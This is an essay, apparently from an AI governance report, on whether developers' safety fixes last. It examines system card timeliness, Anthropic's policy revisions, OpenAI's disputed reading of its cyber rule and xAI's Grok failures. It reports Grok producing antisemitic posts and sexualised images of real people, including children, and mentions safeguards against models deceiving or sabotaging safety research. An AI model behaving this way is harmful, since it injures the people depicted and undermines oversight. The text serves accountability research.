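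| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 5, 2026 | System card | 0 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | None of its own | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra, by mid-September 2026 | Safety overview | 0 days |

Coverage is four out of six, or 67%. The median lag is 0 days for the four documents, or 12 days if the two missing ones are counted as the latest. If the Pro versions don't count as separate releases, coverage rises to 100% and the median lag stays at 0. The six are not a representative sample, because the Pro versions were included only after critics picked them out. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the counting rule affects the result than of OpenAI's whole record.

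### Whether a Pro version needs its own card

Mahajan and a co-author (2026) made the complaint about the Pro versions in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. They had run GPT-5.2 Pro on a set of biology tests by mistake, which cost $6,000, and it did much better than they expected. They then looked for OpenAI's own safety results for the model and found none.

Readers pointed out that a Pro version is probably the ordinary model making several attempts at once, with software picking the best answer, much as OpenAI had described o3-pro. On this view, the ordinary model's card covers both, because a malicious user could also run that model many times and choose the best result. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post but still recommended that outsiders test such systems.

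Exempting the Pro version from separate tests is reasonable when the ordinary model is far below any dangerous threshold, but harder to justify when it is close to one. For GPT-5, OpenAI ran its biological tests on the Pro version too, because parallel attempts can raise scores and the ordinary model was near the threshold. A sentence in each system card explaining why the Pro version did or didn't need separate tests would settle most of the dispute.

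### Google's cards since Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. On April 16, Google published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called "meager" in comments quoted by Fortune. Google said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and it published a longer report in late June.

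An archived copy of *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's own list, made on November 23, 2026, has 23 Gemini entries dated after that June report. They include small, image and audio models as well as the main ones, up to Gemini 4 Argon. The list doesn't show what share of releases got a card, because it omits any release that never got one. To work that out, an outsider would have to compare it with a separate list of releases. The only gap the page mentions is Gemini 2.0 Pro, which a footnote describes as "released as an experimental model only".

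The dates on the list are mostly those of the latest update, so they can overstate the lag between a model's release and its first card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, which implies a lag of 94 days, but a surviving copy of the first card shows that the lag was 22 days.

A card's update date can still set an upper limit on when Google first published it, because Google can't update a card before publishing it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1, 2025, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on October 7, Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, Gemini 3 Pro Image on November 20 and Gemini 3 Flash on December 17. The list gives each model's card the same date as its release, so all five cards were out by launch day. The other two entries from those months, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, have a September update date, which doesn't show how long after release the cards first appeared.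 Dataconomy (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Flash had no card and that a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

Cutting the delay from 22 days to zero is a clear improvement, and the steady run of entries suggests that it lasted. It is less certain that Google would have kept it up without pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay in August 2025, so Google still faced criticism while it was publishing on time. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A legal requirement is probably better for the public than relying on goodwill, but it makes the later cards weaker evidence of a change inside Google.

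There is less evidence about the content of the model cards. In its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google promised extra reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, noted at the time that Google had last published such results in June 2024, for a model announced that February. A fair check would be to look for those results in the card for each main model since then. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google a B− for information sharing, the same as OpenAI and below Anthropic's B+, but that grade also covers public policy and incident reporting, among other things.

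### Reasons for publishing late

The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states Google's policy of publishing a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available. The argument for waiting is that a preview is still changing, so a long report might describe a model the company is about to replace.

This is a good reason to delay the long report, but it doesn't justify having no document at all, because the people who can use a preview can also misuse it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) argues that late results are also less useful, because a model may already be in wide use by the time they appear. It found that 87% of developers' published evaluations of their own models came out at release, which suggests that results missing on launch day often don't arrive later. Google's later practice of having a card ready on launch day answers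 this objection, and an outsider can record separately how late the short card and the long report are.

The same reasoning applies to an exemption for experimental models. The exemption is defensible for a trial with a few hundred chosen testers. If anyone with an account can use the model, calling it experimental does not change the risk, and the model should be counted.

It is sometimes better to release a fix before its documentation is ready. The ChatGPT update of October 3, 2025, was meant to help the model respond to people in distress, and OpenAI estimated that it cut poor responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which contains the test results, came out 24 days later. Delaying the update until then would have been worse for users. But OpenAI presumably had some results before the release, and could have published a preliminary table of them on October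 3.

### A punctual document with less in it

Suppose the developer in the constructed example publishes its next card on launch day, but the card no longer includes the biological weapons test. Coverage and lag would be perfect, and only the content measure would detect the omission.

A test may be missing for a good reason. On its 2025 hub, OpenAI described "saturation", in which models improve until an old test can no longer tell them apart. Its standard test for harmful content had reached that point, so OpenAI added harder ones. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI also reported a trial that estimated how often the model would misbehave in conversations resembling real use. These changes made the documents more informative, though they interrupted the series of comparable scores.

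OpenAI's card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) still covers three of the hub's four original subjects: harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. It adds sections on health, users under 18 and whether the models obey restrictions. The fourth subject was whether a model follows the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request. The card's robustness section has no heading for this, but it does cover a related problem that requires a different test, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

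Outsiders can reasonably accept a developer's decision to retire a test if the developer announces the change, explains why, and reports results from the old and new tests together at least once. Without that overlap, they cannot tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or an easier test.

### When the risk moves inside the company

All these figures cover only public releases. OpenAI could have published a prompt, detailed card for each one without telling outsiders anything about the internal prototype that mainly drove the Hugging Face breach. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using evidence gathered by June 3, 2026, had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. They credited Google with adding internal use to its safety framework, though that addition is not a report on any particular model.

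OpenAI has since begun to apply its documentation to earlier stages. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called the most rigorous version an aspiration and said it was still working on the framework. Its GPT-6.2 card in November included a section on internal deployment, and a day later *Managing frontier AI risk* described how OpenAI tests and monitors models that its own staff use.

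A section in a card published at public release reaches readers after employees have started using the model, possibly months after. For this promise, delay should be measured from the start of internal use, and coverage should be measured across training runs as well as releases. Outsiders usually don't know when internal use began or how many training runs there were. OpenAI could state in each card when staff first had broad access to the model, and report how many large training runs it had started and how many had safety documentation beforehand. Outside assessors with access to its training records could then check the count.

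## Whether the fix survives later policy revisions

A fix meets the fifth criterion if the promise behind it stays as strong after the developer rewrites its policy. A revised safety framework can omit the rule that required a test, just as a new model's system card can omit the test itself. Developers revise their frameworks often enough for this to matter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

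### Following one promise through several versions

Suppose the developer that missed its biological weapons test adds a sentence to its framework: "We will test every model, including updates, before release and publish the results." A year later the sentence reads, "We will test every major model before release and publish a summary." In the next version, the company "will assess significantly more capable models and may publish its findings". Neither revision removes the promise, and each would look minor in a list of changes, but the company would no longer have to test the kind of update that caused the original failure.

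To check whether a fix survives later revisions, an outsider can split the promise the developer originally made after the failure into what the company will do, to which models, by when, and whom it will tell. The outsider then looks in every later version for the sentence that serves the same purpose, which may share no words with the original. It helps to compare each version with the original promise, to catch slow drift, and with the version before it, to catch a promise that the company strengthened and later cut back.

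| Mark | When it applies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The duty and its scope are the same | "Before release" becomes "prior to release" |
| Strengthened | The duty covers more, or leaves less to discretion | The company adds models that only its staff use |
| Moved | The same duty now appears in another document | The rule goes into a testing manual |
| Replaced by an equivalent | A different method covers the same risk as well or better | A harder test replaces one that every model passes |
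| Weakened | The duty is narrower, later or optional | "Every model" becomes "every major model" |
| Deleted | No sentence does the job any more | The framework no longer mentions the test |

A promise marked as moved needs a second check, because the new document may be unpublished, or easier to change than the old one.

### When a weaker promise is a reasonable revision

A company may weaken a rule because the rule was wrong. Four questions help distinguish such a revision from erosion, in which a company weakens a promise because it has become inconvenient.

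- *Did the company publish a reason?* The reason should address the clause that changed. A general remark about flexibility would fit any change.
- *Is the original risk still covered?* If another measure now deals with it, the loss of the old wording matters little.
- *Did the change come just before the rule would have applied?* A company that drops a rule months ahead gives up less credibility than one that drops it in the week it would have cost something.
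- *Who approved it?* Approval by the managers whom the rule constrains is worth less than approval by someone who gains nothing from the change.

The second question probably matters most because it directly concerns safety. Timing is the easiest to check but can mislead, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first prepare to follow it.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made a small change that narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of its models. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revision also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time eight days later. It published a specific reason for the change, arguing that the main danger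 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model and that few employees could steal one. The argument is respectable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it several months earlier.

### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy and reported on how well it had followed that version. Anthropic (2026) still lists the four shortfalls and its response to each on its page of policy updates.

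- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
- It had changed its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring. It clarified the passage and said it would deal with ambiguities proactively in future.
- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, the techniques that get a model to perform at its best, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic began to track these gaps.
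- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for between current models and dangerous ones. It said its methods could not measure such a margin reliably, and the new policy asked for informal forecasts instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for disclosing them, since outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay. The report also shows that someone inside the company was comparing practice with policy.

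But two of the four responses changed the rule to fit the practice, which can be real corrective action. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. If so, the deadline was itself a cause of poor testing. A company that only wanted to stop missing the deadline would also lengthen it. Anyone tracing these promises should therefore compare later versions with the 2023 rule, because the 2024 version already includes some loosening.

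Anthropic also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance. The second version of the policy set out new procedures for internal governance and outside input.

### What happened to the remedial clauses

Version 2.2 was the last version before a complete rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026. The change log lists no changes to the remedial clauses between October 2024 and version 2.2. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

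| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late testing | Reassess after six months of improvements, or after a fourfold rise in effective training scale | Publish a Risk Report, with test results for all public models, every three to six months | Replaced by a rough equivalent |
| Ambiguous wording | Follow the judgement of the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy, and aim to clarify the text in the next update | The officer interprets the policy | Weakened |
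| Poor elicitation | Test with the resources a realistic attacker would have, including a stated minimum | Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | Weakened |
| Safety margin | Forecast informally how far results may improve before the next tests | No such forecast | Deleted |
| Staff reports of breaches | Anonymous reports to the officer in charge; regular updates to the board | A choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to that officer; quarterly updates to the board | Strengthened |
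| Public information about breaches | "Periodically release information" on internal reports of possible breaches | "May provide public notice" of confirmed breaches that involve a material safety risk | Weakened |
| Outside check on procedure | A third-party review about once a year | The same | Kept |

Some of the marks matter more than others. For public models, the new reporting interval is arguably better than the old testing interval because anyone can check when the reports appear. It does less for unreleased models, because a Risk Report has to cover them only if Anthropic decides they pose significantly greater risks than models it has already reported on.

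The rewrite weakened the clause on ambiguity, but Anthropic kept following the old wording. Version 3.1, released five weeks later, clarified two passages that readers had questioned. The clause on outside review of procedure survived intact, but that does not show that a review took place, because the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result. Anthropic could show that one did by naming the reviewer and giving the date.

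The most serious loss is the promise to release information about possible breaches, because it was the closest thing in the policy to a duty to repeat the disclosure of October 2024. If Anthropic found four similar shortfalls today and again judged the risk minimal, this promise would no longer require it to tell the public. Other clauses partly fill the gap by requiring Risk Reports to describe notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report and to identify the published goals Anthropic missed, but a shortcut in testing might not fall under either requirement.

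Some changes are visible only in intermediate versions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report, while version 3.4 requires the company only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Version 3.0 also gave unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic explained the second change by saying that a growing company needs to hold some sensitive information more closely. On both points the current text is still at least as strong as version 2.2, so comparing only those two versions would miss both weakenings.

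### The wider policy after February 2026

The remedial clauses were a small part of the rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under the original policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved the strictest standards into the recommendations. Anthropic now promises to delay its models to meet those standards only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors control catastrophic risk. In the second case, it must match or exceed their efforts.

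Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But his argument is serious, because a rule that attaches severe consequences to an honest test result can corrupt the testing.

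Gallagher draws a different lesson, writing for the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI over its Astra releases. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. On this account, Anthropic's good intentions made little difference because it faced the same pressure as other companies.

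Anthropic had warned that it might do something like this. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that the policy had always said its key commitments could change if other developers did not make similar ones. Version 2.2 did include such an exception, but it was narrower than the rewrite. It let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.4 says the situation it is meant to prevent, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed the rule in advance instead of waiting to use the exception.

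Besides Risk Reports, the rewrite also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which Anthropic calls public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals after the company completes or changes them, which makes them unusually easy to trace. One goal was to develop an internal method for defeating its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic recorded this goal as complete in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target.

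Version 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The Trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. External review has already produced a public disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

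### Applying the four questions to the rewrite

The rewrite does well on the first question, because Anthropic explained the central change at length. The approval process was less reassuring. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. This process was the same before and after the rewrite.

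Whether the revised policy still covers the original risk depends on the part of the policy. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against the use of its models for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. For more advanced dangers, it replaced a promise to keep risk acceptable with a promise to report the risk and explain why it went ahead. Such reports can help the public and the company's staff object, but they do not keep a dangerous model contained.

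The timing is harder to judge. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. Reaching that threshold would have required little more of Anthropic, though the timing looks suspicious. The old policy required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on much the same subject on February 10.

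The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was much more demanding. It covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and required, at a minimum, protection against theft by states. Version 3.0 kept a similar threshold but attached different consequences to it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company had revised the definition twice since February, so it might not have reached the old threshold on the same date. Still, the announcement came less than nine months after the rewrite, and under the old policy it could have triggered the most expensive rule.

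That announcement also partly supports Karnofsky. Anthropic admitted in a document for investors that it had passed a major danger threshold, which would have been much harder if the admission had forced it to stop work. But the admission was easier partly because the policy now requires less of the company when it passes such a threshold.

Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes stop without being required to. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Like OpenAI's pause in August, this is good evidence of what the company's leaders wanted at the time, but it does not bind their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time" its recent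 voluntary steps. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as the current policy.

### When a company changes a rule by interpreting it

A company can also change what a rule requires without editing it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

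Fortune (2026) says the framework requires special safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read a High rating as the only condition for this requirement. On that reading, the safeguards were due before release because the model was rated High, but OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

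OpenAI read the same rule as requiring the safeguards only if a model with high cyber ability also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work by itself for long periods. OpenAI said the Midas Project was wrong, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can act only briefly has fewer chances to sabotage anything. OpenAI had also deployed what it called its most comprehensive set of cybersecurity safeguards, which Fortune (2026) lists as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence. But these mostly guard against people misusing the model, and the complaint was about what the model might do on its own initiative.

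The weakest point in OpenAI's position is that it excused the model based on long-range autonomy, the condition it was least able to test. As Gallagher notes, the company said it had no robust way to measure such autonomy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

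OpenAI's interpretation does worse than Anthropic's rewrite on the four questions. OpenAI gave a reason, but it explained its reading in the safety report for the model the rule would have affected, and it was judging its own rule. That reading covered the original risk only if OpenAI's estimate of the model's autonomy was right.

The safety report clarified the rule in the looser direction, but a document about one model does not amend the framework. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since rewritten the clause. The framework update it announced in August 2026 would be an obvious place to do so. If the new text includes the autonomy condition, an outsider who follows the Midas Project's reading should mark the promise as weakened and date the change to February, when OpenAI first acted on it. If the new text drops the condition, OpenAI will have accepted its critics' reading.

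Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other developers, where an exception to a published commitment became known only when the company needed it. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised new evaluations for any update that materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones.

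Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy partly addressed ambiguities by requiring the company to resolve them using its own judgement and then try to fix the text. A stronger rule would require the company to follow the stricter reading until it had published the fix. The company would occasionally apply an unnecessary safeguard, but it would have a good reason to write clearly.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

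California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Developers that sign the EU code of practice must keep a change log that explains how and why they updated the framework, and must send the updated text to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. Neither set of rules requires a developer to get permission before weakening a promise, and SB 53 sets no standard for a good justification.

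These duties also apply only to the document a developer uses for legal compliance. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Gallagher calls Anthropic's framework significantly thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without changing the text that California enforces. It explained the change anyway, so the public lost little information, but a less forthcoming company with the same arrangement could say nothing.

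A useful justification lets a reader see which protection was removed and why. Anthropic's justifications have varied in how well they do this. Its change log for October 2024 explains eleven changes, including the longer testing interval, and its log for version 3.4 gives reasons for three of the five changes. The entry for version 3.0, by far the largest revision, is two sentences long and refers readers to Anthropic's announcement of the new policy. Anthropic also links to a redline, a copy marked to show every change, for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but a table could clearly show what happened to each old commitment. Without one, a reader has to compare the old and new policies to discover that the forecasts and the promise to release information on breaches are gone.

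### How freely a company should be able to change its promises

The case for letting developers revise their promises is strong when a promise concerns method. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified that testers should spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, and the company later found that such details went out of date as research advanced. Anthropic also used three definitions of its threshold for automated research between February and July 2026, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". If it had been unable to revise the first definition, it would have been measuring the wrong thing.

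A promise that a company can revise whenever it likes gives the least assurance when keeping it would hurt the company most. Anthropic's defenders are right that the policy always allowed for revision, so outsiders should have read the promise to pause as a statement of the company's intentions at the time, and given it less weight than many did.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because many of the disputed clauses do not concern testing methods. Research progress can make a testing technique obsolete, but it does not make a missed deadline harder to disclose publicly. A company can therefore be free to improve its tests without changing its duties to disclose, consult and accept outside review.

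A delay before a weaker rule takes effect would also help. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they applied, while the current version allows it to publish them on the same day. With a 90-day delay, a company could still correct its mistakes, but it could not relax a safeguard in the week a model was due to meet it. It would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for three more months, but that seems a small drawback if outsiders could rely on its promises for at least that long.

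## What a repeated failure, or its absence, shows

All five criteria concern the fix itself. An outsider can also check whether the company later fails in the same way. The answer is easy to misread, even though it seems like the most direct evidence available. A later failure may have nothing to do with the earlier fix, and a clean record may reflect luck or unreported failures.

### Recurrence by cause

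A failure recurs when a later failure has the same cause, whether or not the two look alike. Take the developer that shipped an update without its biological weapons test because the release software let it through. Suppose it later ships a model without its cyberattack test for the same reason. This is a recurrence, because nobody fixed the software. If another model instead goes out with no valid biological weapons result because a contractor supplied a faulty test that passes everything, the symptom is the same as in the first failure but the cause is new, so it is not a recurrence.

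Counting every later scandal is also a mistake. If the same developer leaks its customers' billing records, the leak may be serious, but it is not evidence about the release block. Large companies have a scandal in most years, so a critic who counts them all will judge even durable fixes cosmetic.

Counting by cause is difficult because people can describe a cause as narrowly or as broadly as they like. "An engineer misread the rule on March 3" can never recur, while "the company puts speed before safety" explains almost any later failure. It helps to write down the cause before the next failure, and to ask separately whether the fix, if fully in place, could have prevented or shortened that failure. If the cause was the same but the fix could not have helped, the fix was too narrow. If the cause was new but the fix, such as a monitoring team, should have helped anyway, the fix is not working.

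### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. (The company now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.) Grok failed publicly several times within a year, and xAI explained most of the failures, so its record is a good one to test for recurrence.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions, told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed the change. On May 14 someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called this an unauthorised modification that broke its internal policies. Engadget's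 *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes the three fixes it announced:

- It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and its revision history.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

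By xAI's own account, both failures happened because one employee could change Grok's live instructions without approval. In xAI's favour, it apparently had a review process by May, since it said that whoever made the change had got around it. But a review that one person can skip leaves the cause in place, so the May failure counts as a recurrence. Reversing the change in February was only a correction, while the review rule xAI announced in May was aimed at the cause.

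### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

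xAI apologised. It blamed "deprecated code" in an update that had made Grok likely to echo extremist posts by users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI identified the instructions responsible, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and said that the underlying language model was not at fault.

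Musk gave a different account, saying he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model, according to Maginative. Ian Bicking, in a comment republished by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, also doubted that a prompt change could explain it all, because similar changes do not make other companies' models produce racist output.

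Whether July had the same cause as May depends on what went wrong in May. If the problem was a rogue employee, July was a new failure, because it was caused by xAI's own update, which nobody has suggested was unauthorised. But both times, and in February too, new instructions reached the public before anyone had found out what Grok would say when following them. The May fixes didn't address this, since they controlled who could change the prompt but did not require anyone to test the result. If Musk was right about the model, the case for a shared cause is weaker, because in May Grok had mostly followed a specific instruction.

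The fixes announced in May should have helped more than they did. IT-Online quotes xAI's promise that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". Yet Willison found that the line about not being afraid to offend never appeared in the published history. xAI may not have known that the old code was live, but in that case it was publishing what it believed were Grok's instructions. Publication would probably have shortened the failure but not prevented it, because readers had no power to stop a change. They could already see the "politically incorrect" line before July 8, and it stayed in place.

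The new review may have covered edits to the prompt but missed a change elsewhere in the code that altered what Grok received. The monitoring team should have helped whatever the cause. xAI said it noticed undesired responses on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. If the 16 hours began at 11 p.m., the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., at least three hours after xAI noticed. The monitoring may therefore have worked, and the response may have been slow.

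### The sexualised images of early 2026

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. People began asking Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. It also cites researchers' estimate of about 3 million in total in under two weeks, including around 23,000 of children.

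xAI mostly blamed users. On January 4, 2026, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On January 15 it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was at the same time facing suits that argued the opposite. In November it said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

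The misuse was foreseeable, even though users chose to make these images and no filter stops everyone. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. It also reported that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

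It would be unfair to call the image scandal a recurrence of the unauthorised edit in May, because the two failures had little in common. Nobody appears to have changed Grok without permission this time, so a review of prompt edits could not have prevented the scandal. The argument for a shared cause is that xAI's leadership disliked restrictions and its safety team was too small to insist on them. KEYT cites a source who said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring", and *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) relays a former employee's claim that he wanted Grok to be "more unhinged". Even if these accounts are right, they explain the weak image safeguards much better than why someone broke xAI's own rules in May.

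The link with July is closer. Musk said then that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and it was again with the images. Its published safety rules prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material. But Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that the rules also told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that the word "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. However, xAI traced the July posts to leftover code that it could remove within a day, whereas the image editor was a deliberate product, and deleting a few lines from the prompt in July could not have made it safe.

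The most plausible shared cause is that xAI released both changes without first testing how far users could push Grok. None of the fixes announced in May required such testing.

Monitoring, again, should have helped regardless. One widely reported image dates from December 28, a week before xAI's warning to users and 18 days before it announced the block. A team watching Grok's public replies around the clock would almost certainly have noticed thousands of images an hour. Perhaps the team did not cover images, or no longer existed, or saw the problem and lacked the authority to stop it.

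Legal cases may show whether a repair was durable or cosmetic. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. Virginia accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. A European Commission investigation was still open on December 3, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). European law requires X to assess its service's risks every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok.

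### Whether xAI still publishes its prompts

In mid-July 2025, xAI was publishing its prompt changes. It had found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web for its own surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, and that it looked up Musk's opinions when a user asked for its own. Willison (2025) links to the corrections on GitHub. Willison had recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, because the manual process had clearly failed. Automatic updates would have been a stronger action by the hospital ranking, since nobody would have had to remember to publish.

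xAI seems to have stopped updating its published prompts about seven months after the promise. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) described xAI as regularly releasing its prompts. The institute's next index, which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, dated the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page that tracks GitHub activity, also listed the last change as six months old. xAI's *Release Notes* show that the company kept releasing products after that update, including a revamped image generator in January 2026 and Grok 4.20 in March.

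The gap covers the months after the image scandal, when Grok's safety instructions most needed revision. Either xAI left those instructions alone or it changed them without publishing the new text. Outsiders could still read more of Grok's instructions than of ChatGPT's or Gemini's, because OpenAI and Google published no system prompts for their deployed models. That matters when comparing companies, but xAI's remediation should be judged by whether xAI kept its own promise.

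### How little a clean record proves

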